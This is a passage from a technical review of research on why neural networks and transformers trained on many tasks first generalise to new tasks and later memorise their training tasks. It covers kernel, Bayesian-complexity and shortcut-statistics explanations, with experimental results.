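| 3 | Estimates the task from the examples | Covariance, or how the tasks spread around the mean |
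| 5 | Begins to pull the estimate towards particular training tasks | Skewness, or lopsidedness |
| 7 | Pulls it further | Kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution |

The last column explains why the generalising solution resembles an unfinished memorising one. Ridge regression is optimal when tasks come from a normal distribution, which is completely described by its mean and covariance. A finite list of tasks is never perfectly normal, so it also has its own skewness, kurtosis and other higher-order statistics. If we replace the list in the memorising formula with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, we get ridge regression adjusted to that mean and covariance. Apart from this adjustment, the two solutions differ only because of the list's higher-order statistics, which a kernel learns last.

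The correspondence is only approximate. For tasks whose average is zero, the degree-three predictor recovers about *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1) of a new task on average, which approaches 1 slowly as the number of examples grows. Ridge regression recovers more, partly through a degree-five component unrelated to memorising. Turnbull and Simon show that truncating the power series of the memorising formula gives the wrong coefficients for the degree-three predictor, because the kernel gives the best fit available at each degree.

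The main example has five coefficients, seven examples per context and 16 training tasks. In the first phase, the kernel predicts from the mean training task alone. In the second phase, it learns the degree-three component, and its error on new tasks drops almost to that of ridge regression. In the third phase, the higher components move each estimate towards the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises to that of the memorising solution. Error on the training tasks falls throughout all three phases.

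Turnbull and Simon could run this experiment with up to 50,000 contexts, and their measurements agree well with the theory over that range. The theoretical curve continues to 10¹² contexts, and the late climb in error lies beyond the range they measured. They also adjusted the inputs in each context so that they spread evenly in all directions, which largely removes the difference between ridge regression and a degree-three predictor. The good match in the second phase is therefore partly a result of this adjustment. Because kernel regression is fitted from scratch for each number of contexts, the curve compares separate learners, as do the dipping curves collected by Loog and Viering.

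A second experiment deals with most of these weaknesses. Turnbull and Simon trained random-feature networks, which have two layers but train only the second, leaving the first at its random starting weights. They trained the networks step by step on fresh contexts, with four coefficients, five examples and eight tasks. Within single training runs, the measured error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution after between 10⁵ and 10⁶ contexts, and was lowest when the network had fully learned the degree-three component. It rose again from about 10⁷ contexts, as the degree-five component appeared.

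The networks did this without feature learning, that is, without changing the quantities they compute internally from their input. The degree-three component is a fixed polynomial in the data, and a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate it. So transfer could appear and then fade without one circuit forming and another replacing it. Fixed features are very inefficient, though. To make the exact kernel experiments feasible, Turnbull and Simon had to design a kernel that leaves out most of the components irrelevant to the answer.

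### Changing the tasks without changing their number

If higher-order statistics cause memorisation, the number of training tasks, *T*, should matter only indirectly. A larger random sample of tasks looks more like a normal distribution because its skewness and kurtosis shrink roughly as 1/√*T* and its spread becomes more even. A small set of well-chosen tasks could have the same advantage.

Turnbull and Simon tried this with four tasks of three coefficients each. They adjusted the tasks to have mean zero and equal spread in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per context, a random-feature network began to learn the degree-three component after about a million contexts and later solved new tasks almost perfectly. When training ended, at nearly a billion contexts, it still showed no sign of memorising its four tasks. This was a single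 run, and according to the theory the network would eventually memorise. But four tasks is very few, given that Raventós and colleagues' transformers failed on new tasks after training on 32.

Turnbull and Simon's attempt to reproduce the effect of task diversity is weaker evidence. Random-feature networks trained on up to 1,024 tasks moved from the memorising solution towards the generalising one as the number of tasks grew. But they stopped each run once its error came close to what they had predicted for the degree-three component. They estimate that learning the degree-five component would have needed at least a hundred times as many contexts. The experiment therefore shows how well the networks perform at the intermediate stage for each level of diversity, but not which solution they would reach after long training.

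Transformers do learn features, so they might behave quite differently. To find out, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on the problem with eight coefficients, 16 examples and always 256 tasks. All the sets of tasks had mean zero and equal spread in every direction, but they differed in their higher-order statistics:

| Set of 256 tasks | Skewness | Kurtosis | Result over 300,000 steps |
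|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sample | As sampled | As sampled | Approached the generalising solution, then memorised |
| Symmetric, partial kurtosis | None | 0.3 times its starting value | Began to memorise later |
| Symmetric, no kurtosis | None | Almost none | Kept generalising throughout |

In a symmetric set, every task *w* has a partner −*w*, so skewness and all other odd statistics are zero. The first remaining memorising component should then be the degree-seven one, which depends on kurtosis.

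This is the best evidence for the incomplete-memorisation view. Task diversity was the same throughout, so it can't explain the result, and a theory of much simpler models had predicted the order in which the transformers would memorise. It's less clear which statistic was responsible. The ordinary set differs from the others in skewness as well as kurtosis. When Turnbull and Simon constructed the symmetric sets, they reduced a sixth-order statistic along with kurtosis, so both may have contributed to the last result.

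The experiment also does not rule out an explanation based on circuits. A circuit that identifies the training task might form more slowly when the tasks are arranged more like a normal distribution, which would produce the same curves. Turnbull and Simon measured the transformers' errors, not their internal mechanisms. The result does show that an explanation based only on the number of tasks is incomplete.

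### Rules and copies in generative models

A similar problem arises with image generators, which can produce new images even though copying their training images exactly would give the lowest training loss. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) reports two important times in the training of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The models begin to produce good new images at the first time and begin to copy training images at the second. The gap between the two grows with the size of the training set, so training can stop in between.

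Wang and colleagues trained image generators on pictures with a parity rule and found that the time taken to learn the rule and the time at which memorisation starts depend on different things. They count a rule as learned when more than 90% of generated images obey it, and memorisation as started when more than 10% are exact copies of training images. The time needed to learn the rule depends strongly on the size of the groups, as the first section described, but little on the number of training images *N*. Memorisation starts at about 35*N*¹·¹⁴ steps, whatever the size of the groups. With 4,096 images, that is roughly 460,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 to learn the rule for groups of three.

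The period between the two times can disappear. For groups of six, generators trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorised before they could learn the rule, while those trained on about 4,000 to 16,000 images learned it. Wang and colleagues found the same two times in GPT-style models, which produce pixels one after another, but both came earlier. By their formula, memorisation in these models starts at only about 6,700 steps with 4,096 images.

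A generator's errors follow a sequence much like the three phases of the kernel. At first, its loss is the same on training images and random black-and-white patterns. The loss then becomes lower on all images that obey the rule, including those outside the training set. The loss on training images separates from the loss on other valid images only when copying begins. The generator learns what all its training images have in common well before it learns what distinguishes them from other valid images.

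The degree of a rule also seems to matter here. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that every image must have a fixed number of positive pixels. Although this rule involves all 36 pixels, the generators learned it about as fast as the product rule for groups of two. A low-degree expression can enforce the count because it depends on a sum, whereas a product over a large group has a high degree.

Still, a model can memorise without first learning the rule. Generators that never learned the rule began copying after about the same number of steps as those that did. This is consistent with the kernel theory, which says only that low-degree components are learned first, not that they contain the rule. In a group of nine pixels whose product must be +1, any eight look completely random, so no statistic involving fewer than nine pixels reveals the rule. A half-memorised set of such images therefore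 contains nothing that generalises. Incomplete memorisation produces transfer only when what the model learns first is also what new cases share.

These experiments are only partly comparable to tests on held-out tasks, because they test whether a generator can produce new images under the rule it trained on, not whether it can perform a new task. Once the generator starts copying training images, its rule accuracy dips only slightly, because copies of valid images are also valid, but its output becomes less novel. The novelty is modest even before copying begins, since most of the valid groups of pixels it produces had appeared in training and its new images mainly combine familiar groups in new ways.

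### How far the explanation reaches

Turnbull and Simon write that learning a generalising solution "is really just underfitting the memorizing solution". This describes how the solution arises, but does not make it less general. In the one-coefficient example, the constant-times-*S* predictor is an underfitted version of the tanh curve, yet it gives reasonable answers for coefficients well outside the range of its training tasks. It also follows the examples when they contradict both tasks on its list. Under the definition in the first section, such a procedure can count as a learned rule for linear tasks if its approximation error is acceptable, even if the model was moving towards a different solution.

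Raventós and colleagues had considered underfitting three years earlier and concluded that it could not be the whole explanation. They trained their smaller model for 2 million steps, on about a billion sequences, to see whether runs with many tasks would turn towards memorisation with more training. Runs with more than 1,024 tasks did not, although the power law for smaller numbers of tasks predicted that they would have by then. The weights of the models trained on many tasks also resembled those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. There was no barrier of higher training loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, whereas large barriers separated models trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks from the model trained on unlimited tasks.

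Turnbull and Simon's theory partly answers this objection. More tasks mean weaker higher-order statistics, so memorisation should take longer, possibly longer than any feasible run. Raventós and colleagues caution that their runs were finite and used a falling learning rate. But a gradual weakening does not obviously produce a sudden break in the power law, and a purely kernel-based account does not easily explain why a billion sequences produced no turn towards memorisation. It remains open whether transformers above the threshold would eventually memorise.

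Raventós and colleagues also ruled out a cruder form of the incomplete-memorisation view, in which the model stores every training task but only vaguely. They replaced each task in the memorising formula with a small cloud of possible tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate task diversity, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified formula. The result does not rule out Turnbull and Simon's version, which is imprecise in a different way. Their degree-three predictor keeps only the mean and covariance of the whole set of training tasks.

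Memorisation can also be incomplete because the model memorises only some of the tasks. In the next-state experiments of Gibson and colleagues, this happened when the model was trained on more than about 256 tables. They scored each table separately by comparing the model's predictions with those of the counting method, and found that the share of tables memorised rose along an S-shaped curve during training. Extrapolating the final shares suggests that the model would memorise none beyond roughly 5,000 tables. The average error on training tasks can therefore hide a mixture of tasks that are fully memorised and tasks that are not memorised at all, which is different from a coarse memory of every task.

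Turnbull and Simon restrict their analysis to linear tasks with normally distributed inputs. They believe something similar holds for in-context learning more widely but do not try to prove it, and they support their method for finding the kernel's components with numerical checks rather than a general proof. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the comparison to a related family of tasks, in which the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. More task diversity narrows the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for both a kernel learner and a feature learner. However, the kernel learner becomes less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improves on new ones. Kernels therefore share only part of the behaviour of more flexible models.

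Turnbull and Simon offer their theory as an explanation of the fading that Singh and colleagues discovered in the picture-labelling experiments, but those experiments are harder for it to explain. The flipped test swaps the trained labels, so a model that remembered them perfectly would score 0%. A rough memory would mislead the model less often, giving a score between 0% and 50%. The small model of 2025 scored above 50% before it fell to zero, so it must at first have been doing something other than remembering its labels badly.

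## The view that the learner trades fit against complexity

Both views so far require the learner to find what works for new tasks before what works only for the training tasks. The third view gives a reason for that order. The learner behaves as if it were weighing each solution's fit to the training data against its complexity. A general procedure for fitting a line stays the same however many training tasks there are, whereas a memorising solution has to contain a list of them. Early in training, there is too little evidence that the list improves predictions, so the learner uses the simpler solution. With more data, the evidence accumulates until the list's small advantage in accuracy outweighs its extra complexity.

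Bayesian statistics compares hypotheses by combining their fit to the data with their prior probability, which here is higher for simpler solutions. A hypothesis's posterior probability is its prior multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The prior dominates the posterior until there is enough data for the fit to outweigh it.

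### From ridge regression to a list of tasks

Carroll and colleagues developed this view for the regression problem of the last section, in which ridge regression is the generalising solution. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, each on a set of 1 to 32,768 tasks. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so all the models shared one training task.

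That shared task let Carroll and colleagues compare the models directly. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences from the task and recorded 16 predictions per sequence, so each checkpoint's behaviour was described by 8,192 numbers. They then applied principal component analysis to the checkpoints of all the models together, to find the directions in which these lists of numbers varied most. When the first two directions are plotted, each training run appears as a path. The second direction largely matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorising solution, although they had left both formulas out of the analysis.

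| Training tasks | Course of the error on new tasks | Step at which it was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No approach to ridge regression | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | Partial dip, then memorisation | 1,360 to 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards ridge regression, then rises to the memorising solution | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | 24,900 to 29,700 |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | 28,300 or later |

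With very few tasks, the paths go straight to the memorising solution. As the number of tasks grows, they bend further towards ridge regression before turning away, and with 362 or more tasks they reach ridge regression and stay there. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because the turning points coincide with the lowest error on new tasks. The bend alone would be weak evidence, because even a random walk produces curved paths in this kind of plot, and the two directions plotted cover only 27.5% of the variation.

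The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to the second direction. The model makes these predictions after only two to four examples, too few to determine eight coefficients, so they depend heavily on which tasks it treats as possible.

### A measure of complexity

All these models have the same number of weights, so that number cannot measure differences in their complexity. Carroll and colleagues instead used the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. To estimate it, they moved the weights at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and measured the average rise in loss.

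The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For a Bayesian learner with *n* training samples, the theory gives approximately

log(P_gen / P_mem) = (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n − (ℓ_gen − ℓ_mem) n

P_gen and P_mem are the posterior probabilities of weights near the generalising and the memorising solution. For each solution, λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity, and ℓ is the average loss on the training data. If the memorising solution is more complex and more accurate, the complexity term favours the generalising solution and the loss term favours the memorising one. The loss term scales with *n* and the complexity term only with log *n*, so the posterior favours the memorising solution once *n* is large enough.

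Carroll and colleagues use this trade-off to explain the ranges in the table. A short list of tasks is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so there is no general phase. A longer list is more complex than ridge regression but still clearly more accurate, so there is a general phase, but it ends. With a very long list, the gain in accuracy is so small that the switch from ridge regression to the list would happen only after a great deal of data.

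The measurements by Carroll and colleagues mostly agree with this view. The gap in loss between the two formulas shrinks as tasks are added. The estimated complexity of the memorising models rises with the number of tasks, and passes that of the ridge-like models at about the point where transience begins. However, it unexpectedly stops rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that the models had memorised their tasks imperfectly. Carroll and colleagues also could not measure the complexity of memorising several hundred tasks, because no model memorised that many.

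They also estimated complexity during training. For some of the smaller training sets in the transient range, the estimate jumped at around the step where the error on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the model switched to a more complex solution. For the larger sets the jump was faint or missing, possibly hidden by a decline in estimated complexity that occurred in all the models late in training.

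### The posterior-odds formula

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. They assume that the model's prediction is a blend of the memorising and the generalising solutions, and that the weight on the memorising one is 1/(1 + e^−η). The quantity η is the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of memorising:

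η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔK = log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

*N* is the number of training steps. ΔL is the average loss of the generalising solution on the training tasks minus that of the memorising solution, so it measures how much better memorising fits those tasks. The constant γ sets how much weight this difference gets. The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because a network learns less from each further step than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

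*K* is the complexity of a solution, defined as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each solution, compressed it together with any data it needs, and used the size of the smallest file they could get. The memorising program needs the whole list of tasks, so its file grows with the list. The constant β adjusts how heavily complexity counts for a transformer.

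In an invented example, α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.05 and ΔK is 10. On one new task, the generalising solution gives the right answer, 2, and the memorising solution gives 1.

| Training steps | γN^(1−α) ΔL | η | Weight on memorising | Answer on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% | 1.99 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.01 |
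| 160,000 | 20 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 |

The preferred solution changes at 40,000 steps. Error on the training tasks falls throughout, because the blend keeps moving towards the memorising solution. If a larger set of tasks reduced ΔL to 0.02 and raised ΔK to 20, the change would come at a million steps, 25 times as late, and a researcher who stopped at 160,000 would see only lasting generalisation. With a handful of tasks, the memorising solution could be the simpler one, in which case ΔK would be negative and the formula would favour memorising from the outset.

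### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three problems. In the first, the model receives balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The generalising solution counts the balls of each type so far and adds one to each count, while the memorising solution compares the counts with the urns it has stored. The second problem is linear regression. In the third, the model labels an item that also appears, with its label, earlier in the input. The generalising solution copies that label, while the memorising solution does not use the examples in the input, so it is in-weights learning.

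For each problem, they trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and repeated this with different input lengths, numbers of dimensions and network widths. This produced 72 grids of results, each covering 11 training runs at many checkpoints. In each grid, they fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the conditions and used the rest to check the fit.

The formula's predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs. On average, they accounted for 97% of the variance in regression. They agreed with the model 92% of the time in classification, and the average rank correlation for the urns was 0.97. The formula also tracked which solution a model was closer to, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three problems.

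Generalisation was transient only at moderate task diversity. Models trained on few tasks memorised them immediately, while models trained on many often kept generalising until training ended. In classification, generalisation often rose and then fell at only one or two of the task counts tested. The transformers trained on the urn task had a single layer and never formed the matching circuit used in picture labelling, so transience does not require that circuit.

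Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the model is equally close to both solutions:

N\* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted from this that *N*\* would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the urn experiments confirmed it. At the two highest task counts where they saw the change, the models memorised even later than predicted. Raventós and colleagues found slower growth, with an exponent of 0.47, but they measured an earlier moment, when the model is closest to ridge regression.

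The formula is also relevant to whether models trained on many tasks would ever memorise them. Raventós and colleagues found that such models kept approaching ridge regression, and Wurgaft and colleagues present their results as a refutation. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the models approached both solutions at once, but the memorising one faster. These measurements are consistent with the earlier ones, because the models were still getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the models to move away from it eventually, but their runs were too short to show this.

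Widening the feedforward layers led to more memorisation, and the fitted β fell, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller in a larger network. In Singh and colleagues' picture-labelling experiments, wider models lost in-context learning more gradually, but those experiments widened the network's whole representation of each item. Enlarging a network may therefore prolong or shorten early transfer, depending on which part grows.

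### When the order reverses

If a model learns simpler methods first, it should learn the general method second wherever that method is harder to learn. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) found such a case in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. They trained four-layer transformers on two problems that a model could solve either from the examples in its input or from its weights.

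One problem uses Omniglot characters. Each input has two labelled pictures and a third for the model to label, which shows the same character as one of the first two. Each character's label is 0 or 1, and it either stays fixed or flips occasionally during training. In the other problem, the model sees ten points on a sine wave and predicts another. The wave's height and phase drift from one training step to the next.

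To find out which method a model was using, Ku and colleagues gave it examples from a new task that disagreed with the current training task. They then compared how far its answers were from those implied by the examples and from those implied by the training task. On the resulting score, a value near 1 means the model followed the examples, and a value near 0 means it followed the training task stored in its weights.

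On Omniglot with fixed labels, the models first followed the examples and gradually moved to stored labels, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments. On the sine waves, however, they first answered from their weights and came to rely on the examples later, especially when the example points contained little noise.

The difference makes sense given what each method has to learn. For Omniglot, the weights must store labels for 1,623 characters, while the in-context method only needs to find a match and copy its label. For the sine waves, the weights can store one curve, while the in-context method has to fit a new curve to ten points. In the run that showed the reversal, one curve was also a fairly good guess for the training waves because, by the drift formula, their height and phase varied only a third as much as those of the freshly drawn test waves.

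Ku and colleagues measured how hard each method was to learn by training models in conditions that suited only that method and adding up the loss over all 50,000 steps. The in-context method had the lower total on Omniglot, and the in-weights method had the lower total on the sine waves. These totals come close to restating the result, because a low total largely reflects how quickly the loss fell. A further experiment gives better evidence that difficulty determines the order in which the methods appear. When the researchers reduced the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, which makes the labels much easier to store, the models began by using stored labels, scoring below 0.2, and switched to using the examples later.

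*Softmax ≥ Linear* states the usual finding as a general rule, that a model able to use either in-context learning (ICL) or in-weights learning (IWL) "will first do ICL, but gradually switch to IWL". The sine waves and the reduced Omniglot set are counterexamples. A model can also end with a memorised list without first going through a general phase, as Carroll and colleagues' models with one to four tasks did. Generalisation comes first only when the general method is easier for that learner to acquire from that data. Failure on held-out tasks early in training is therefore poor evidence that a model will never solve them.

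The reversal is still consistent with a trade-off between fit and complexity. On the sine waves, the method that uses the examples is more complicated, but it is also more accurate when the points are clean. However, "simple" has to mean simple for a particular network, and the size of a compressed file may not reflect that. In three of Wurgaft and colleagues' classification conditions, for example, the transformers memorised short lists of items straight away, although the two programs compressed to about the same size. To get a good fit in those conditions, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five.

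### Does the formula explain anything?

A smooth formula with adjustable constants may fit training curves without revealing what causes them. Turnbull and Simon stress that their theory does not require fitting curves to training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues can reply that their formula uses only three constants per grid, whereas an earlier method fitted a separate blend for every condition, which would require more than 900 numbers for many of the grids. They also tested the formula on conditions they had not used for fitting, and predicted how the time to memorisation would grow. These checks are less demanding than they sound, because the test conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones.

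The account explains the transformers' behaviour only if complexity is measured independently of that behaviour. The fivefold correction does not meet this requirement, because the researchers introduced it after seeing what the transformers did. Turnbull and Simon's altered sets of 256 tasks raise another difficulty. The sets were equally long and should take about the same space to store, yet the transformers memorised them at very different times or not at all. The formula could accommodate this if memorising the altered sets improved accuracy less, or if its measure of complexity reflected more than the length of the list.

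This view also does not describe early training, where it would give nearly all the weight to the generalising solution even in an untrained network. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once a model's outputs are close to some blend of the two solutions, and they fitted it to outputs on training tasks, not new ones. Other problems may also need more than two candidate solutions. Gibson and colleagues compare four for next-state prediction, including one that ignores the order of the states.

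### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting in small steps, so it can reach only solutions that lie along a downhill path. Carroll and colleagues accept this difference but suggest that training follows some principle, not yet worked out, that is similar to Bayesian selection.

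Training can come closer to the Bayesian picture if it includes the right kind of noise. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. If run for long enough, this procedure samples weights from a distribution with the same form as a Bayesian posterior. The model reproduces the effect of task diversity, but it is far simpler than a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

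The Bayesian account implies that a learner should always end up memorising, yet Carroll and colleagues' transformers trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including too little training, too small a network and a loss of flexibility late in training, but do not settle on one. Wurgaft and colleagues' models often stopped partway to the memorising solution when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant. Gradually reducing the rate could bring them closer to the predicted path. But in one regression setting this worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps and failed when it had risen over 5,000, even though neither ΔL nor ΔK depends on the learning-rate schedule.

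A more serious mismatch is that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' small model struggled on data that only in-context learning could solve, even though such data give the strongest possible evidence for that method. The posterior odds depend only on each solution's fit and complexity, so they leave out the help that in-context learning normally gets from sharing parts with the hybrid method.

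## The view that early scores need no general rule

The fourth view attributes early gains on held-out tasks to their surface resemblance to the training tasks. The earlier views instead credit the model with something that works on new tasks in its own right, whether a separate method, a coarse estimate or a simple solution. Held-out tasks usually call for the same kinds of answer as the training tasks, use the same words or closely match a few particular training tasks. On this view, a model early in training learns these surface features first, and its held-out score rises because they happen to help there too, like the cue in the first section's worked example. If so, early gains should be largest where the surface overlap is greatest, and should vanish on questions where the surface feature points to a wrong answer.

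### Answer formats and common answers

Many tests count an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model can fail by answering in the wrong form. Suppose each question in a held-out task offers two options. A model replies with a full sentence 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the options at random, so it scores about 5%. After training on other tasks with short answers, it always names an option and scores 50%, although its choices are still random.

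Something like this may explain part of the success of instruction tuning, in which developers train an existing language model on many tasks written as instructions with answers. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) compares tuned models with a guesser that picks at random among the permitted answers. The guesser scored 42.6% on exact matches, about the same as the instruction-tuned model TK-Instruct when it had trained on fewer than five examples per task. Another tuned model, T0, scored below the guesser on classification tasks, mainly because only 64% of its answers had the right format. So a model can score below chance without misreading the question. TK-Instruct may also have matched the guesser's score without guessing, by getting different questions right. Comparing accuracy on well-formed answers alone would help to show whether it was guessing.

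A model can also improve by learning which answer is most common. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies the single output that gives the lowest average loss if a network ignores its input. For squared error, this is the mean of the training answers. The paper proves that deep linear networks (several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them) learn this constant first if they have bias terms (trainable numbers that don't depend on the input) and the data has a certain symmetry. In these networks, each component of the solution grows along an S-shaped curve governed by the term e^(−2st/τ), where *t* is training time, τ depends on the learning rate, and *s* is the component's strength in the training data. A component twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, and bias terms strengthen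 the component that all inputs share.

Image networks went through the same early phase on handwritten digits and small photographs, and so did people who learned a similar task over three days. Networks without bias terms could also show it if their inputs were correlated.

A constant answer can look like transfer if the baseline is wrong. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of the questions in both the training tasks and a held-out task. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% on the held-out task while ignoring the questions. The correct baseline is therefore 70%, not the 50% of a coin toss, and there is no early transfer to explain. The same model would score 30% on a held-out task where "no" is right 30% of the time.

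### Word frequencies and word sequences

Language models have many more shortcuts available. In a test of choosing between "is" and "are", for example, a model that relies only on which word tends to follow which will choose "are" after "the dogs". It will wrongly choose "is" after "the dogs near the house", because "house is" is more common than "house are". If the verb directly follows its subject in four-fifths of the test items, the model scores 80% without having learned anything about subject-verb agreement.

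In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how far such statistics account for models' predictions. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights on sentences absent from the training data. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding one to four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

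The models first matched single-word frequencies. Their predictions then moved away from these and towards the statistics of longer sequences, and finally the changes slowed down. Two non-transformer designs went through the same phases. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar order in a language model with about 3 million weights, which learned word pairs, then common longer sequences, and then a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text.

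At the peak of the frequency phase, a weighted combination of word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This share later fell, but after the earliest steps it was never below half. English text follows word frequencies to some extent, so any good predictor of English will too, and the later agreement doesn't show that the models rely on them. The largest Pythia models began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the last phase, when these simple statistics explained least of their behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were by then using more complex cues. Word statistics therefore explain early predictions better than they explain later benchmark scores.

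A more direct test is to use data that keep only the simple statistics of each class. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image networks first classify by the mean and covariance of the pixels. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on ordinary photographs in ten classes and tested them throughout training on synthetic images. These images had the mean and covariance of a class but were otherwise as random as possible, and to a person they looked nothing like the class. The researchers also edited photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited photographs to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared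 with the 10% expected from guessing.

The early success later faded, and accuracy often ended below 10%, although it fell little on simple images such as handwritten digits. For the edited photographs, the fall is an improvement, because the network now recognises an aeroplane edited to have the statistics of a bird as an aeroplane. The synthetic images provide stronger evidence for the sceptical view because they were built from low-order statistics alone, so early success on them requires no knowledge of what the objects look like. However, they are a new kind of input for classes the network trained on rather than a held-out task.

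Belrose and colleagues also gave Pythia models random text that preserved only the frequencies of single words or of word pairs. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The second fall probably has a different cause, because later checkpoints of the largest model predicted better further into a passage, which suggests that they were inferring the statistics from the passage itself. A model may therefore do well on the same test by using stored frequencies early in training and in-context learning later.

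A shortcut can also determine a model's answer when the model already contains the information needed for a better one. *Detection Without Suppression* studies the same kind of test as the sentence about Mary and John. At a point when the Pythia model with 160 million weights chose the right name only 41% of the time, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal values, with 99% accuracy, whether a name had been repeated. The same kind of classifier reached about 89% on an untrained network, so training had added only about 10 percentage points. The attention heads that later suppress the repeated name still had little effect.

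### Skills that fade in a small language model

The story-trained model of Li and Sreedhar is harder to classify. Its word associations mostly emerged at consistent times across five runs and then lasted, but its skills in sentence endings, adjective order and modal continuation collapsed. Accuracy on modal continuation, presumably the choice of what follows a verb such as "can", fell from 87% to 66%.

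Whether the model ended below chance depends on how many answers it could choose from, which these percentages don't show. In a balanced choice between two answers, chance is 50%, so the final scores for modal continuation (66%) and adjective order (64%) would be above chance, and the score for sentence endings (24%) would be far below it. A score of 24% would be about chance with four options, and far above chance if the model had to pick the next word from its whole vocabulary.

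Word frequencies could explain the early scores on sentence endings. A model that has learned little else gives a full stop a fairly high probability everywhere, so it does well wherever a full stop is the right answer, and may do worse once it has learned more specific continuations. Adjective order would require learning at least word pairs, since the frequencies of "big" and "red" don't determine which comes first. But Li and Sreedhar's evidence mainly concerns where in the network the change took place, so it doesn't establish what the model relied on when its score peaked.

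In two further training runs, they compared the peak and final checkpoints by activation patching, which copies internal values from one forward pass of a network into another. Patching the first three blocks raised accuracy on sentence endings by 38.3 percentage points in one run and 23.3 in the other. The smaller effect has a z-score of 1.83, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. They also disabled attention heads one at a time and found one critical head in each run, but not the same one.

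Some heads had reversed their role, so disabling them helped on one test and hurt on another. Disabling a head that had only weakened did not help. Li and Sreedhar take this as evidence that the heads had not generally deteriorated. A change of function fits the displacement view at least as well as the view that the early score came from a cue. Li and Sreedhar present the result, which comes from one small model, as a source of hypotheses, and say they have located the decline but not fully explained it.

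### Instruction tuning and similar examples

A held-out task can resemble particular training tasks so closely that it is barely new. Suppose a model trains on judging whether restaurant reviews are positive, and the held-out task is to do the same for film reviews. If the model links "wonderful" with positive and "dreadful" with negative, it will do well on both. If the held-out instructions reverse the labels, the same associations will lead to the wrong answer for almost every review.

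He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, studied when transfer appears during instruction tuning of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Scores on unseen tasks, measured by exact matches and overlap with the reference answers, rose from about 15 to over 35 in ten steps. Those steps covered 160 examples from a training set of 746 tasks, so the model had not yet seen most of its training tasks. Across three collections of tasks, the loss on unseen tasks reached its minimum within 50 steps.

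This is very early transfer, but it does not show when the model learned a rule. LLaMA-2-7B had already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, and 160 examples may have just brought out existing abilities. Part of the gain could also come from learning the answer format, which raises exact-match scores and lowers the loss.

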